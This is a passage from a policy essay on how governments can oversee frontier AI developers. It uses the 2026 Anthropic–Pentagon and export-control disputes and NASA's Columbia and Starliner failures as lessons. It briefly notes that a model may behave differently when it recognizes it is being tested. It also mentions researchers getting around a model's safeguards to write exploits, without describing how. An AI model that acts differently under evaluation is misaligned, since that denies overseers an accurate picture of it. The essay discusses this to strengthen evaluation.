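Anthropic, the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the phrase, and the company refused on February 26.

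According to jhallard, the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms. Instead, on March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The designation could have done far more damage. Hegseth first announced it on social media in terms that, taken literally, would have forced Nvidia, which does business with the military, to stop selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The formal version was much narrower. Anthropic told its customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that contractors could keep using Claude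 for everything else.

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on all but one of its claims and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government technology. The majority opinion, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), made three points about the contractor's behavior:

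- Anthropic built restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing things that government users asked for.
- The two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way overseas, so the Pentagon could not be sure the model would work when needed.
- The Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, and not because of the company's support for AI regulation.

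The majority decided that a supplier could be a "supply chain risk" without meaning any harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to deal with sabotage and deception. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that contractors may now be excluded for openly enforcing the terms of their own licenses. CCIA's members have an interest in saying so, but Henderson made much the same point. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would.

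The designation failed to make Anthropic drop either of its limits, and the company's revenue grew by about 144% in the following quarter. The Pentagon, which had provided very little of Anthropic's income, lost a supplier it had wanted to keep.

The dispute also suggests that more government leverage would not necessarily make AI safer. NASA generally used its buying power to demand extra precautions, whereas here the buyer wanted the developer to remove two of its restrictions. Someone who thinks the military should decide how to use its own tools will not see that as a loss of safety, but a government with more leverage over developers could use it to demand either more restrictions or fewer.

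### The June shutdown

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad, to limit who could use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national access, including its own employees. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an analysis by the government contracts team at the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

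The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major supplier of computing power to Anthropic, got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The Cairo Review notes that officials offered no public evidence and that many details remain classified or disputed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown was justified.

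Almost 20 days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, quickly share information about ways around its safeguards, set aside computing power for joint research, and report malicious activity. It also installed a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the filter and called it "extraordinarily strong".

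The government had never won concessions like these through a federal contract. Anthropic was taking in about $127 million a day that quarter. If the two models accounted for 25% of its revenue, which is only a guess, 20 days without them would have cost it around $640 million, more than three times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Breaking export controls is also a crime. The government had cut Anthropic off from one customer in March, but in June it stopped the company from serving anyone with its newest models.

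The demands also differed, which may explain as much as the penalties do. In February the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the two bans it had kept even for national security customers. In June the Commerce Department wanted better security and earlier access, and Anthropic had already offered to work with the government on both.

Other developers noticed, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after the government asked it to. This cooperation was still voluntary under Trump's June 2 executive order, but the Commerce Department had shown on June 12 that it could take a model away from its users in an afternoon.

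NASA wrote down its requirements before companies bid, so the companies knew what would count as meeting them. Lutnick, by contrast, reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but gave no criteria for deciding. Five senators wrote to the administration in August asking which agency decides that a model is too risky, by what standard, and how a company can appeal. They worried that customers would switch to freely downloadable Chinese models, which Washington cannot turn off. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this kind of regulation would have a "chilling effect" on research, and predicted another standoff within six weeks.

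### The argument over ownership

Some people conclude from these confrontations that the government should own the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI firms for a public wealth fund, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further. Trump administration officials have also discussed taking shares in developers or a cut of their profits, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Fortune objected that buying into companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year would be closer to a bailout.

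In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization on safety grounds. Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and notes that some researchers building it put the chance of human extinction above 10%. The public cannot see inside the labs, so it must take their owners' word for what happens there. On this view a contract would not solve much, because the government would still rely on people it has no reason to trust.

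Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, focus more on incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic each began by promising to put humanity's interests ahead of the market's, and Schneier and Sanders think both ended up putting the market first. If the companies' founding intentions could not withstand investors' demands, a $200 million contract is unlikely to. However, Schneier and Sanders propose that the government step in only if the markets reject the two companies.

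Some Pentagon agreements pay AI developers to forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this a conflict of interest in comments the institute republished. Independent experts could do the forecasting instead, which would not require nationalizing the developers.

The R Street Institute objects that government control would replace competition with politics. Officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would focus on pleasing them to keep their protection and contracts. The institute cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set US airline routes and fares until regulators and airlines had grown so close that Congress abolished it. It also fears that a government with a stake in AI companies would influence what their models tell people,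 and points to U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant.

The warning about political pressure is strong after the events of 2026, and it applies to large contracts as well as to ownership. No contract can guarantee that the officials who manage it will care only about safety. The airline example is weaker, because the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled prices and routes, while the FAA regulated safety and continued to do so after the board was abolished. R Street itself accepts general rules that apply to everyone and prefers them to state ownership.

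jhallard's objection is practical. Researchers at frontier labs can easily find other jobs, many are already rich, and some joined for ideological reasons. If the government forced a lab to remove safeguards its staff believed in, the best people would leave, investors would take fright, and the government would end up controlling a company that had fallen behind. No contract or order can make a researcher do their best work. The Pentagon dispute does not really test this prediction, because Anthropic never had to build the model the Pentagon wanted. jhallard also concedes that the argument gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research, since a lab run by a few executives and their machines would be much easier to coerce.

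Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) also argues against nationalization, on the grounds that employers want AI in order to cheapen labor and changing the owner would not change that. A safety contract would not change employers' reason for wanting AI either.

Khanna, a columnist for Singapore's Straits Times, wants the state to be a referee. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) takes seriously the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who compare AI to nuclear technology and want to nationalize parts of the industry. Khanna replies that governments can fence off a reactor but not code that is already on millions of laptops. Khanna grants that their case is strongest for the companies training the most capable models, but expects state ownership to make those models slower to arrive and less capable, even if safer, though people who think the models are arriving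 too fast would count the delay as a benefit.

A contract binds only the company that signs it, so overseeing the whole industry requires rules that apply to every developer. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of such rules. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety information and submit to independent verification, whether or not the government had ever bought anything from them. It would also block state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

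## Keeping engineers in government who can judge the work

A contract or law can require a company to hand over evidence that its product is safe, but someone in government still has to judge whether the evidence is sound. NASA's shuttle program lost many of the people who could do that during the 1990s. It still had some good ones when Columbia launched on its last mission in January 2003, and they asked the right question within days, but the managers in charge did not see why it mattered.

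### Twenty years of falling foam

The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen at −423°F, so its makers covered it in insulating foam to keep ice from forming on the outside. NASA's design rules allowed no debris to come off the critical part of the tank, because the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 tiles because of debris damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known about the debris beforehand.

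The board found evidence of falling foam on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. Some of the largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam shaped by hand where the front of the shuttle was attached to the tank. This ramp had shed foam on at least six flights before Columbia's last one, and NASA missed two of those losses until the board made it review the film again.

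NASA had to solve any problem it classed as an "in-flight anomaly", or show that the problem was harmless, before the next launch. After the first known ramp loss, in 1983, it repaired the shuttle and closed the case without dealing with the foam. By 1992 one NASA office was calling foam damage an "accepted flight risk", while another did not consider it a safety issue.

One serious scare had come in December 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis. The shuttle may have survived only because a thick aluminum plate happened to be underneath. The day after launch, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm.

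In October 2002, a piece of the ramp about a foot long hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended treating the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as the agency had done with every earlier ramp loss it knew about. Managers refused. They asked for a study of the cause but let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

At the review before the first of those flights, the manager of the tank project argued that launching was safe because the ramp's design had not changed and foam had never endangered a shuttle. The design had in fact changed. NASA's headquarters safety office added that there was a 99% chance the ramp would not shed foam. The office had left out three of the earlier losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never been known to shed any. The board put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten.

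### A damage estimate outside the tested range

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the left ramp hit its left wing. Photo analysts spotted the strike the next morning but could not see whether it had damaged the wing. One tracking camera had lost the shuttle, one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The accident board thought cuts to the budget and the camera teams had weakened NASA's ability to film its launches.

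United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran shuttle operations, classified the strike as outside normal experience. That brought in NASA's engineers, as the 1996 contract intended. The two sides formed a Debris Assessment Team led by Pam Madera of United Space Alliance and Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection. Boeing's analysts worked through the holiday weekend and estimated that a piece of foam up to 20 inches long had hit the wing at about 500 miles an hour, which proved very accurate.

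To estimate the damage, they used an equation called Crater, which engineers had first developed in the 1960s to study the effects of tiny meteoroids:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is how far the debris goes into a tile. L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and V is its speed at right angles to the tile. V₀ is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density. For pieces of the same shape, the predicted depth grows in proportion to the diameter, so the equation gives a depth for debris of any size. But engineers had checked those predictions only against pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as big.

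The Crater equation predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because the equation had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris and ignored the tile's denser bottom layer. Nobody knew whether it would also overestimate the damage from debris 400 times larger. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

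The foam had in fact hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. The team had a similar equation for these panels, based on tests with ice in 1984, which indicated that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would go through. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit the panels at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam would not break through because it was lighter than ice, and they did not analyze the panels further, although some of them were uncomfortable with that reasoning. When the team presented its results on January 24, it concentrated on the tiles, and the managers did not ask about the panels.

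### Three requests for pictures

Better pictures might have settled the matter, and military telescopes or satellites could perhaps have taken them. The head of the photo group asked for help on January 17. On January 21 a United Space Alliance manager made inquiries on behalf of employees on the debris team. Rocha wrote to his superiors in the engineering department the same day: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

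On January 22 Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who had received the first request for pictures, asked the Defense Department to start planning to take them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard about this and asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, which they did not. She never asked the debris team, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

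The engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. That meant proving that the damage might be serious, which they wanted the pictures to do. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

Ham and other managers doubted that the pictures would be good enough to help, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph. They also relied on Calvin Schomburg, a NASA engineer who assured them that the damage would be a routine repair. He was an expert on tiles but not on carbon panels. Ham's own technical instincts were sometimes good. Five days into the flight she wrote that the argument for launching after the October foam loss "was lousy then and still is", but she was mainly thinking about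 the next launch.

Ham also believed that nothing could be done for the crew even if the wing was badly damaged. The board later asked NASA to check whether a rescue had been possible. By working around the clock, NASA could have had Atlantis ready to launch by February 10, and Columbia's crew could have made its air last until February 15. This plan assumed that astronauts would find the hole on a spacewalk on the fifth day, that everything would go smoothly, and that NASA would launch a second crew on a shuttle with the same foam problem. A rescue might well have failed, but without pictures of the wing, nobody had a reason to try one.

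### How NASA's engineers had thinned out

The shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. This was partly because, from 1994, the White House budget office insisted that any cost overruns on the International Space Station come out of NASA's human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large program.

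Since the shuttle needed a huge workforce to keep it flying, NASA saved money mainly by cutting staff. The board's figures show how far the cuts went:

| | 1993 | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees working on the shuttle | 3,781 | 2,596 | 1,777 | 1,718 |
| Contractors' employees working on the shuttle | 26,310 | 21,029 | 16,291 | 15,744 |
| Contractors' employees for each NASA employee | 7.0 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

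NASA's shuttle staff fell by 55%, and 57% of that drop came before the new contract took effect in October 1996. At the Kennedy Space Center, where workers prepared the shuttles for launch, NASA's shuttle staff fell from 1,373 to 615, and the center's director threatened to resign unless the agency reversed the cuts. Because of a hiring freeze for most of the decade, few young engineers came in to learn from those who were leaving.

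In 1999, after two close calls on a single flight, NASA asked a team led by Harry McDonald, the director of its Ames Research Center, to examine the shuttle program. McDonald's team reported in March 2000 that some technical areas were "one-deep", meaning they depended on a single person. The team wanted NASA to add its own employees rather than more contractors, and it warned against accepting a risk "solely because of prior success". NASA announced it would stop cutting staff and hire several hundred people at its human spaceflight centers. Two years later, the shuttle program had slightly fewer NASA staff than when the team started work.

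### What the board could prove

The board could be sure of the physical cause because it had the debris, the film and the results of impact tests. It also had the e-mails, logs and transcripts to show who had decided what during the flight. Its view that the staff cuts and the 1996 contract helped cause the accident was a judgment, and there is evidence on both sides.

The poor launch pictures are the most direct evidence that the cuts mattered. Safety staff were also too weak to help much. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they attended the meetings about the foam but did not challenge the analysis. It also concluded that the contract had led experienced engineers to change jobs and left less experienced ones in management.

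But NASA had been accepting foam losses since the 1980s, long before the contract. United Space Alliance had no role in making the tank, and it classified the strike correctly. NASA's own safety office produced the misleading 99% figure. The board's formal statement of the organizational causes includes tight resources, schedule pressure and reliance on past success, but does not mention the contract.

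The quick inspection of Atlantis in 1988, when the program had more staff, is weak evidence for the board's theory. The flight was only the second after Challenger, when everyone was unusually careful, and Atlantis was carrying a robotic arm, which Columbia was not.

More engineers would probably not have saved Columbia unless some of them had been in charge. Rocha and his colleagues already knew they needed pictures. The managers lacked the technical knowledge, or the curiosity, to notice that they were listening to an expert on the wrong material. A government that wants to judge a company's work therefore needs technical people making decisions as well as giving advice.

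The government also needs to retain what its engineers learn. The board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Its director serves for at least eight years, and the office records the reasons for every technical requirement. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA had no comparable training based on its own disasters.

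### NASA tries to rebuild

NASA's leaders now agree that they rely too heavily on contractors. In his directive of February 2026, which *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA’s Core Competencies* (2026) prints in full, Administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that outsourcing had deprived the agency of "critical institutional knowledge" and added well over a billion dollars a year in overhead. He gave managers 30 days to identify contractor jobs that civil servants should do and 60 days to plan the change. He also told procurement staff to include a right to repair in future contracts, so that NASA would get the drawings, software and technical documents it needs to fix equipment itself.

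The directive calls for placing civil servants with companies to learn. *NASA's Demand Pivot* (Turner, 2026) reports that Isaacman later described a more forceful version to a Senate subcommittee. He complained that NASA tends to "sit and wait for our vendors and partners to deliver outcomes", and he wanted engineers from NASA's Goddard center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory to work inside suppliers' plants and push the work along. The Defense Department has stationed engineers at its biggest contractors since the Cold War.

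An engineer who works beside a supplier every day will hear about a problem sooner than one who reads a monthly report. But the engineer may come to see things the supplier's way, especially if NASA also makes the engineer responsible for getting the work finished. The Columbia board worried similarly about NASA's own quality inspectors at Kennedy, who reported to the division that prepared the shuttles. One remedy is to move people regularly, as Naval Reactors does by rotating senior headquarters staff through field jobs.

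In 2025, about a fifth of NASA's employees accepted offers to resign or retire early, and the agency is now trying to rebuild. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which was supposed to supply some of the engineers for Isaacman's plan, laid off 550 people after two rounds of layoffs the year before. NASA also closed the offices of its chief scientist and chief technologist. Congress has since rejected a 24.3% cut to the agency's budget, so NASA has money to hire, but replacing the lost experience will take years. Isaacman's directive also does not commit NASA to changing any particular contract.

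### How well the government can judge an AI model

CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has never had a large staff. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it. Britain had launched the forerunner of its own institute a year earlier with an initial £100 million. An Institute for Law & AI report on preparing for AI emergencies describes the U.S. government's pockets of AI expertise, including CAISI, as typically "small, overextended" and too narrow for a major crisis.

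Pay makes it hard to recruit more engineers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, AI companies often offer new PhDs twice the limit on most federal salaries, and offer senior researchers at least five times the limit. The limit was about $195,000 in 2025, so these packages would be worth around $390,000 for new PhDs and nearly $1 million or more for senior researchers.

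Checking a model takes far fewer people than building one, so the government does not need to match the developers' workforce, but it does need a wide range of skills. The Institute for Law & AI sorts the experts a crisis might call for into eight groups, including people who test models, people who defend computer systems, and specialists in hardware, data and the way AI agents interact. An evaluation team with two people from each group, so that no skill depended on one person, would need 16. If two companies released models in the same month, it would need 32. CAISI would also need biologists, chemists and weapons scientists with security clearances, plus managers and people to run the computers. This rough estimate suggests that a serious evaluator needs dozens of technical staff, and probably more than a hundred if it also does its own research.

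The staff would need enough experience to recognize a Crater problem. Suppose a developer tests its new model with hacking exercises that its engineers checked only on much weaker models. The test will still produce a score, but the new model may have seen similar exercises in training, or it may behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. A less experienced evaluator might only compare the score with the agreed limit, while a better one would also ask which models the developer had checked the test on and what would happen if the result were wrong.

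CAISI showed some of this ability when it tested Anthropic's new filter during the dispute over Fable 5. But Amazon's researchers, not CAISI, had found the weakness the filter was meant to fix. Amazon supplies Anthropic and has its own AI models, so the government relied on a company with interests in the matter to tell it that something was wrong.

### A national laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to set up a National AI Laboratory. A private organization would run it under a long-term agreement, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The lab could then pay more than the civil service does and attract scientists who want to publish their work, which companies often restrict. The federation points out that some leading industry researchers have been looking for university jobs despite the much lower pay.

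It suggests two possible sizes. The smaller would have a few dozen researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Its example of the larger is the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department research center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That budget comes to less than $190,000 per employee, including buildings and computers, so a laboratory that paid its researchers anything like industry salaries would cost much more. Computing would add millions of dollars a year, although testing models that companies have already trained is far cheaper than training new ones.

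The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks military launches for the US Air Force, is a good example of what such a laboratory could do. At the time of the Columbia board's study, it had about 2,200 technical staff. They followed each rocket from its design requirements onward, sent the Air Force a formal letter before launch verifying that it was ready, and reviewed the flight afterward. These launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The board gave the company much of the credit, but the Air Force may also have been using more proven rockets or spending more on each one.

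Aerospace had no schedule or budget of its own to protect when it judged a rocket. The proposed AI laboratory would have other interests to protect, because the federation also wants it to support American AI exports and build trust in American products. It might therefore be slow to announce that an American model was dangerous. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the export work to another organization and funding the safety work separately.

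Federal rules also require an agency that sponsors such a laboratory to have enough expertise to evaluate it. The Commerce Department would therefore still need capable people at CAISI, or it would depend on the laboratory as NASA came to depend on United Space Alliance. The federation recognizes this and wants CAISI to grow too. Recent laboratories of this type have taken about 18 months to set up, and AI developers are likely to release several generations of models in that time.

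### A reserve of outside experts

The Institute for Law & AI believes the government will never employ most of the people it needs in a crisis. Keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much, and the most up-to-date ones work at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at universities, and at nonprofits such as RAND and Redwood Research. The institute therefore proposes a national AI reserve corps, modeled partly on the military reserves. Members would go through security checks in advance, train together, and leave their ordinary jobs for short periods when the government called them up.

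Even the fastest federal hiring routes usually take three to six months. One lets agencies borrow outside staff, but not from for-profit companies, which rules out the AI developers. Another lets agencies bring in consultants, but the consultants cannot do work that regular employees already do. A Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence can take more than a year, and clearances are generally open only to US citizens, which excludes many of the AI researchers in the country. In January 2003, Columbia's managers did not know what pictures they could get because they lacked the necessary clearance. An AI expert without a clearance might likewise be unable to see the intelligence that explained an attack.

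Conflicts of interest would be harder to solve than slow hiring. Many AI researchers own shares in their employers, and few would sell them for a few weeks of government service. The institute also expects companies to resist lending people during a crisis, when the companies would need them most. If an Anthropic model caused the emergency, Anthropic's engineers would understand it best, but they would also have the most reason to play down the company's mistakes. The government could use their knowledge safely only if it had permanent staff who could check what they said.

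## Securing the right to see the developer's data and tests

NASA had engineers who could have judged the thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule, but its agreement with Boeing barred them from giving the company their opinions at key stages of the early design. Investigators reported this in February 2026, 20 months after several thrusters failed with two astronauts on board. They also found that NASA had seen too little of the data behind the capsule. A government trying to examine frontier AI models would face many of the same gaps.

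### The crewed test of June 2024

Starliner had thruster trouble on both of its earlier, uncrewed flights. In December 2019 a timing error made the capsule fire its thrusters far too much, which left it without enough propellant to reach the International Space Station. Ten thrusters also failed on that flight. In August 2021 NASA and Boeing postponed the second flight because 13 of 24 valves in the propulsion system had stuck shut. The capsule reached the station in May 2022, but three thrusters failed on the way. Jared Isaacman wrote in a letter to NASA's staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman*, that the investigations of these flights often stopped at a problem's immediate cause or accepted the problem as unexplained.

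Starliner launched with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on June 5, 2024, for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed. According to *We failed them*, a Space Review article on the investigation, the capsule could no longer move forward, so it could not dock, and the crew had only partial control over where its nose pointed. Flight controllers and the crew got four of the five thrusters working again, and Starliner docked. The investigators later agreed with the decision to continue, because backing away or heading straight home might have made the thruster problem worse.

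Helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters, also leaked from seven of its eight sets of pipes. Engineers spent the summer firing the thrusters in orbit and testing others on the ground at White Sands, New Mexico. They argued bitterly about whether Wilmore and Williams could safely come home in the capsule. Technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data before each meeting.

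NASA brought Starliner back empty in September. During the descent, a thruster failed on the crew module, where the astronauts would have sat. The investigators wrote that a crew would have died if the one remaining backup for that direction of control had also failed. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, about nine months after leaving for a stay of two weeks at most.

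### What NASA could not see, and what it did not ask for

At first, the commercial crew program investigated itself. In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team, which interviewed 66 people and finished its report that November. NASA published it on February 19, 2026, and at the same time belatedly classified the flight as a serious mishap.

The 312-page report contains 61 recommendations but no definite explanation of the thruster failures. According to SpaceQ (2026), the most probable causes were that some of the oxidizer, the chemical that burns with the fuel, had turned to vapor, and that a Teflon part in the valves had deformed and restricted the flow. The investigators were more confident about the organizational causes:

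- NASA's hands-off approach had left it without enough knowledge of the capsule.
- Boeing had done poor engineering work on the propulsion system, which let the thrusters operate outside the conditions they had been tested for.
- NASA wanted two companies that could fly astronauts, and this made its managers more willing to accept risk.

The hands-off approach began with the Space Act Agreements of the program's early years. NASA advised companies under these agreements, but the investigators wrote that its teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases" and could not require companies to resolve the comments they did submit. By the time NASA could enforce its requirements, Boeing had made many of the basic design choices, and changing them would have taken time and money.

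NASA also had little access to data from Boeing's suppliers, according to Briefly's *NASA says Boeing, leadership to blame for Starliner*, a summary of an article in The Register. One of those suppliers, Aerojet Rocketdyne, made the thrusters, and the investigators found that Boeing had not supervised its suppliers closely enough. When the government and the prime contractor both rely on a supplier's word, neither may notice that the supplier tested a part in milder conditions than it will meet in flight.

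Some of the data NASA needed did not exist. On the two uncrewed flights, Starliner sent measurements to the ground at a low rate and did not store them on board, so engineers had too little detail to work out why thrusters had failed. To get that detail, NASA would have needed a contract that required Boeing to record the data, not just one that gave NASA full access to it.

NASA's contract gave it limited access to data from Boeing's flight-simulator training, but the agency never asked for the data and so did not fully analyze the failures that occurred during the training. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 summary of an audit by the agency's inspector general, also traces NASA's overconfidence in Boeing to the company's long experience. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*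 (Howell, 2026) reports that the auditors recommended that NASA have access to companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes, and the agency agreed.

Better access would have solved only part of the problem, because NASA already knew a lot about the thrusters. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might exceed the temperatures their makers had qualified them for, and some had failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the question of heat.

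### Was light supervision to blame?

In *NASA on Starliner*, a post on the space blog Behind the Black, Zimmerman says the investigators drew the wrong lesson, because SpaceX built its Crew Dragon capsule under the same program and succeeded. Zimmerman thinks NASA gave both companies the same freedom and only Boeing misused it, so closer supervision would punish good companies for Boeing's mistakes and drive them away from government work. Zimmerman wants NASA to stop buying from bad companies instead.

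SpaceX's success shows that a capable company can build a safe spacecraft without NASA approving each step. Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026. But its development was not smooth. SpaceX and Boeing had both promised working vehicles by 2017, and a Crew Dragon capsule exploded during a ground test in April 2019, with nobody on board.

NASA may have supervised Boeing more lightly than SpaceX, though the same rules applied to both. NASA had watched SpaceX's cargo capsules fly to the station since 2012, so it knew much more about the company's hardware when the crew version came along. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in 2019 that NASA's requirements had led the company to cut Crew Dragon's seats from seven to four and abandon its plan to land the capsule on its engines. The next year Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew program, said that NASA had perhaps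 spent more time on SpaceX's unfamiliar methods than on Boeing's traditional ones. That fits the inspector general's finding of overconfidence.

SpaceX also makes its own thrusters, which removed one of the gaps that hurt Starliner. With only two companies to compare, nobody can separate the effect of NASA's attention from the effects of experience, suppliers and management.

The most useful comparison would be a Boeing capsule built under close supervision, but there isn't one. The closest substitute is the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, whose main stage Boeing builds. SpaceQ reports that NASA officials have contrasted the rocket with Boeing's capsule, because NASA owns much of the rocket's design and supervises its subcontractors more directly. The rocket worked on its first flight in 2022, but it was years late and far over budget. It also used engines left over from the space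 shuttle, which made it an easier test of Boeing's engineering in at least one respect.

Zimmerman's advice to buy only from good companies assumes that NASA can tell which ones are good. In 2014 NASA trusted Boeing more than SpaceX. Zimmerman accepts that a buyer may have to try several companies for a while to find out, which is reasonable for cargo. NASA is now doing something similar with Starliner. According to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026), the next flight will carry no crew and could launch in December 2026 or January 2027, and NASA hopes to fly astronauts on the following flight by 2028.

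Trying out a supplier is dangerous when a crew is on board, and early access to suppliers' data is one way for NASA to discover a weak one sooner.

### The equivalent records for an AI model

A data right is a contract term that lets the government obtain certain technical information and limits how the government may use it. US federal contracts usually give the government broad rights over data that it paid a company to produce. If the company paid for the work itself, the government's rights are narrower, and officials can normally use the data within the government but not pass it to a competitor. In either case, the company has to hand over only what the contract lists.

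Frontier AI developers pay for nearly all of their own research, so a government buying access to a model could expect few data rights unless it negotiated for them. NASA's experience with Starliner suggests which rights to ask for.

| What NASA lacked on Starliner | The equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| A say at key design stages | Access to versions of the model during training, before the company starts relying on it internally |
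| Test data from subcontractors | Records from data suppliers, cloud providers and outside testers |
| Detailed measurements from earlier flights | Complete logs of what the model did in tests and in use inside the company |
| Boeing's simulator failures | Internal test results, including failed and repeated tests, and reports of incidents |

Training records would show what data the developer used, what behavior it rewarded and how much computing power it used. They could reveal that the developer had trained a model on the questions in a safety test, or had trained a second model that it had not mentioned.

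Access before release matters more when companies use their best models internally for months. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, points out that a week after people began using GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a stronger model on famous mathematics problems. A government that saw models only shortly before their public release would not have seen the stronger model while OpenAI was using it.

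Testing the model by itself can also mislead. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organizations, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against judging a company by one part of what it runs. A developer may have a well-behaved public model and a riskier internal one with wider permissions. A model can also become more dangerous when the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. Similarly, a part in Boeing's thrusters that passed its tests could still fail in the hotter conditions of a real flight.

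So an AI contract would have to specify which logs the company keeps and for how long, and hold the company's suppliers to the same requirements. It should also make delivery automatic, because NASA had to request the simulator data and nobody did.

### What CAISI's agreements allow

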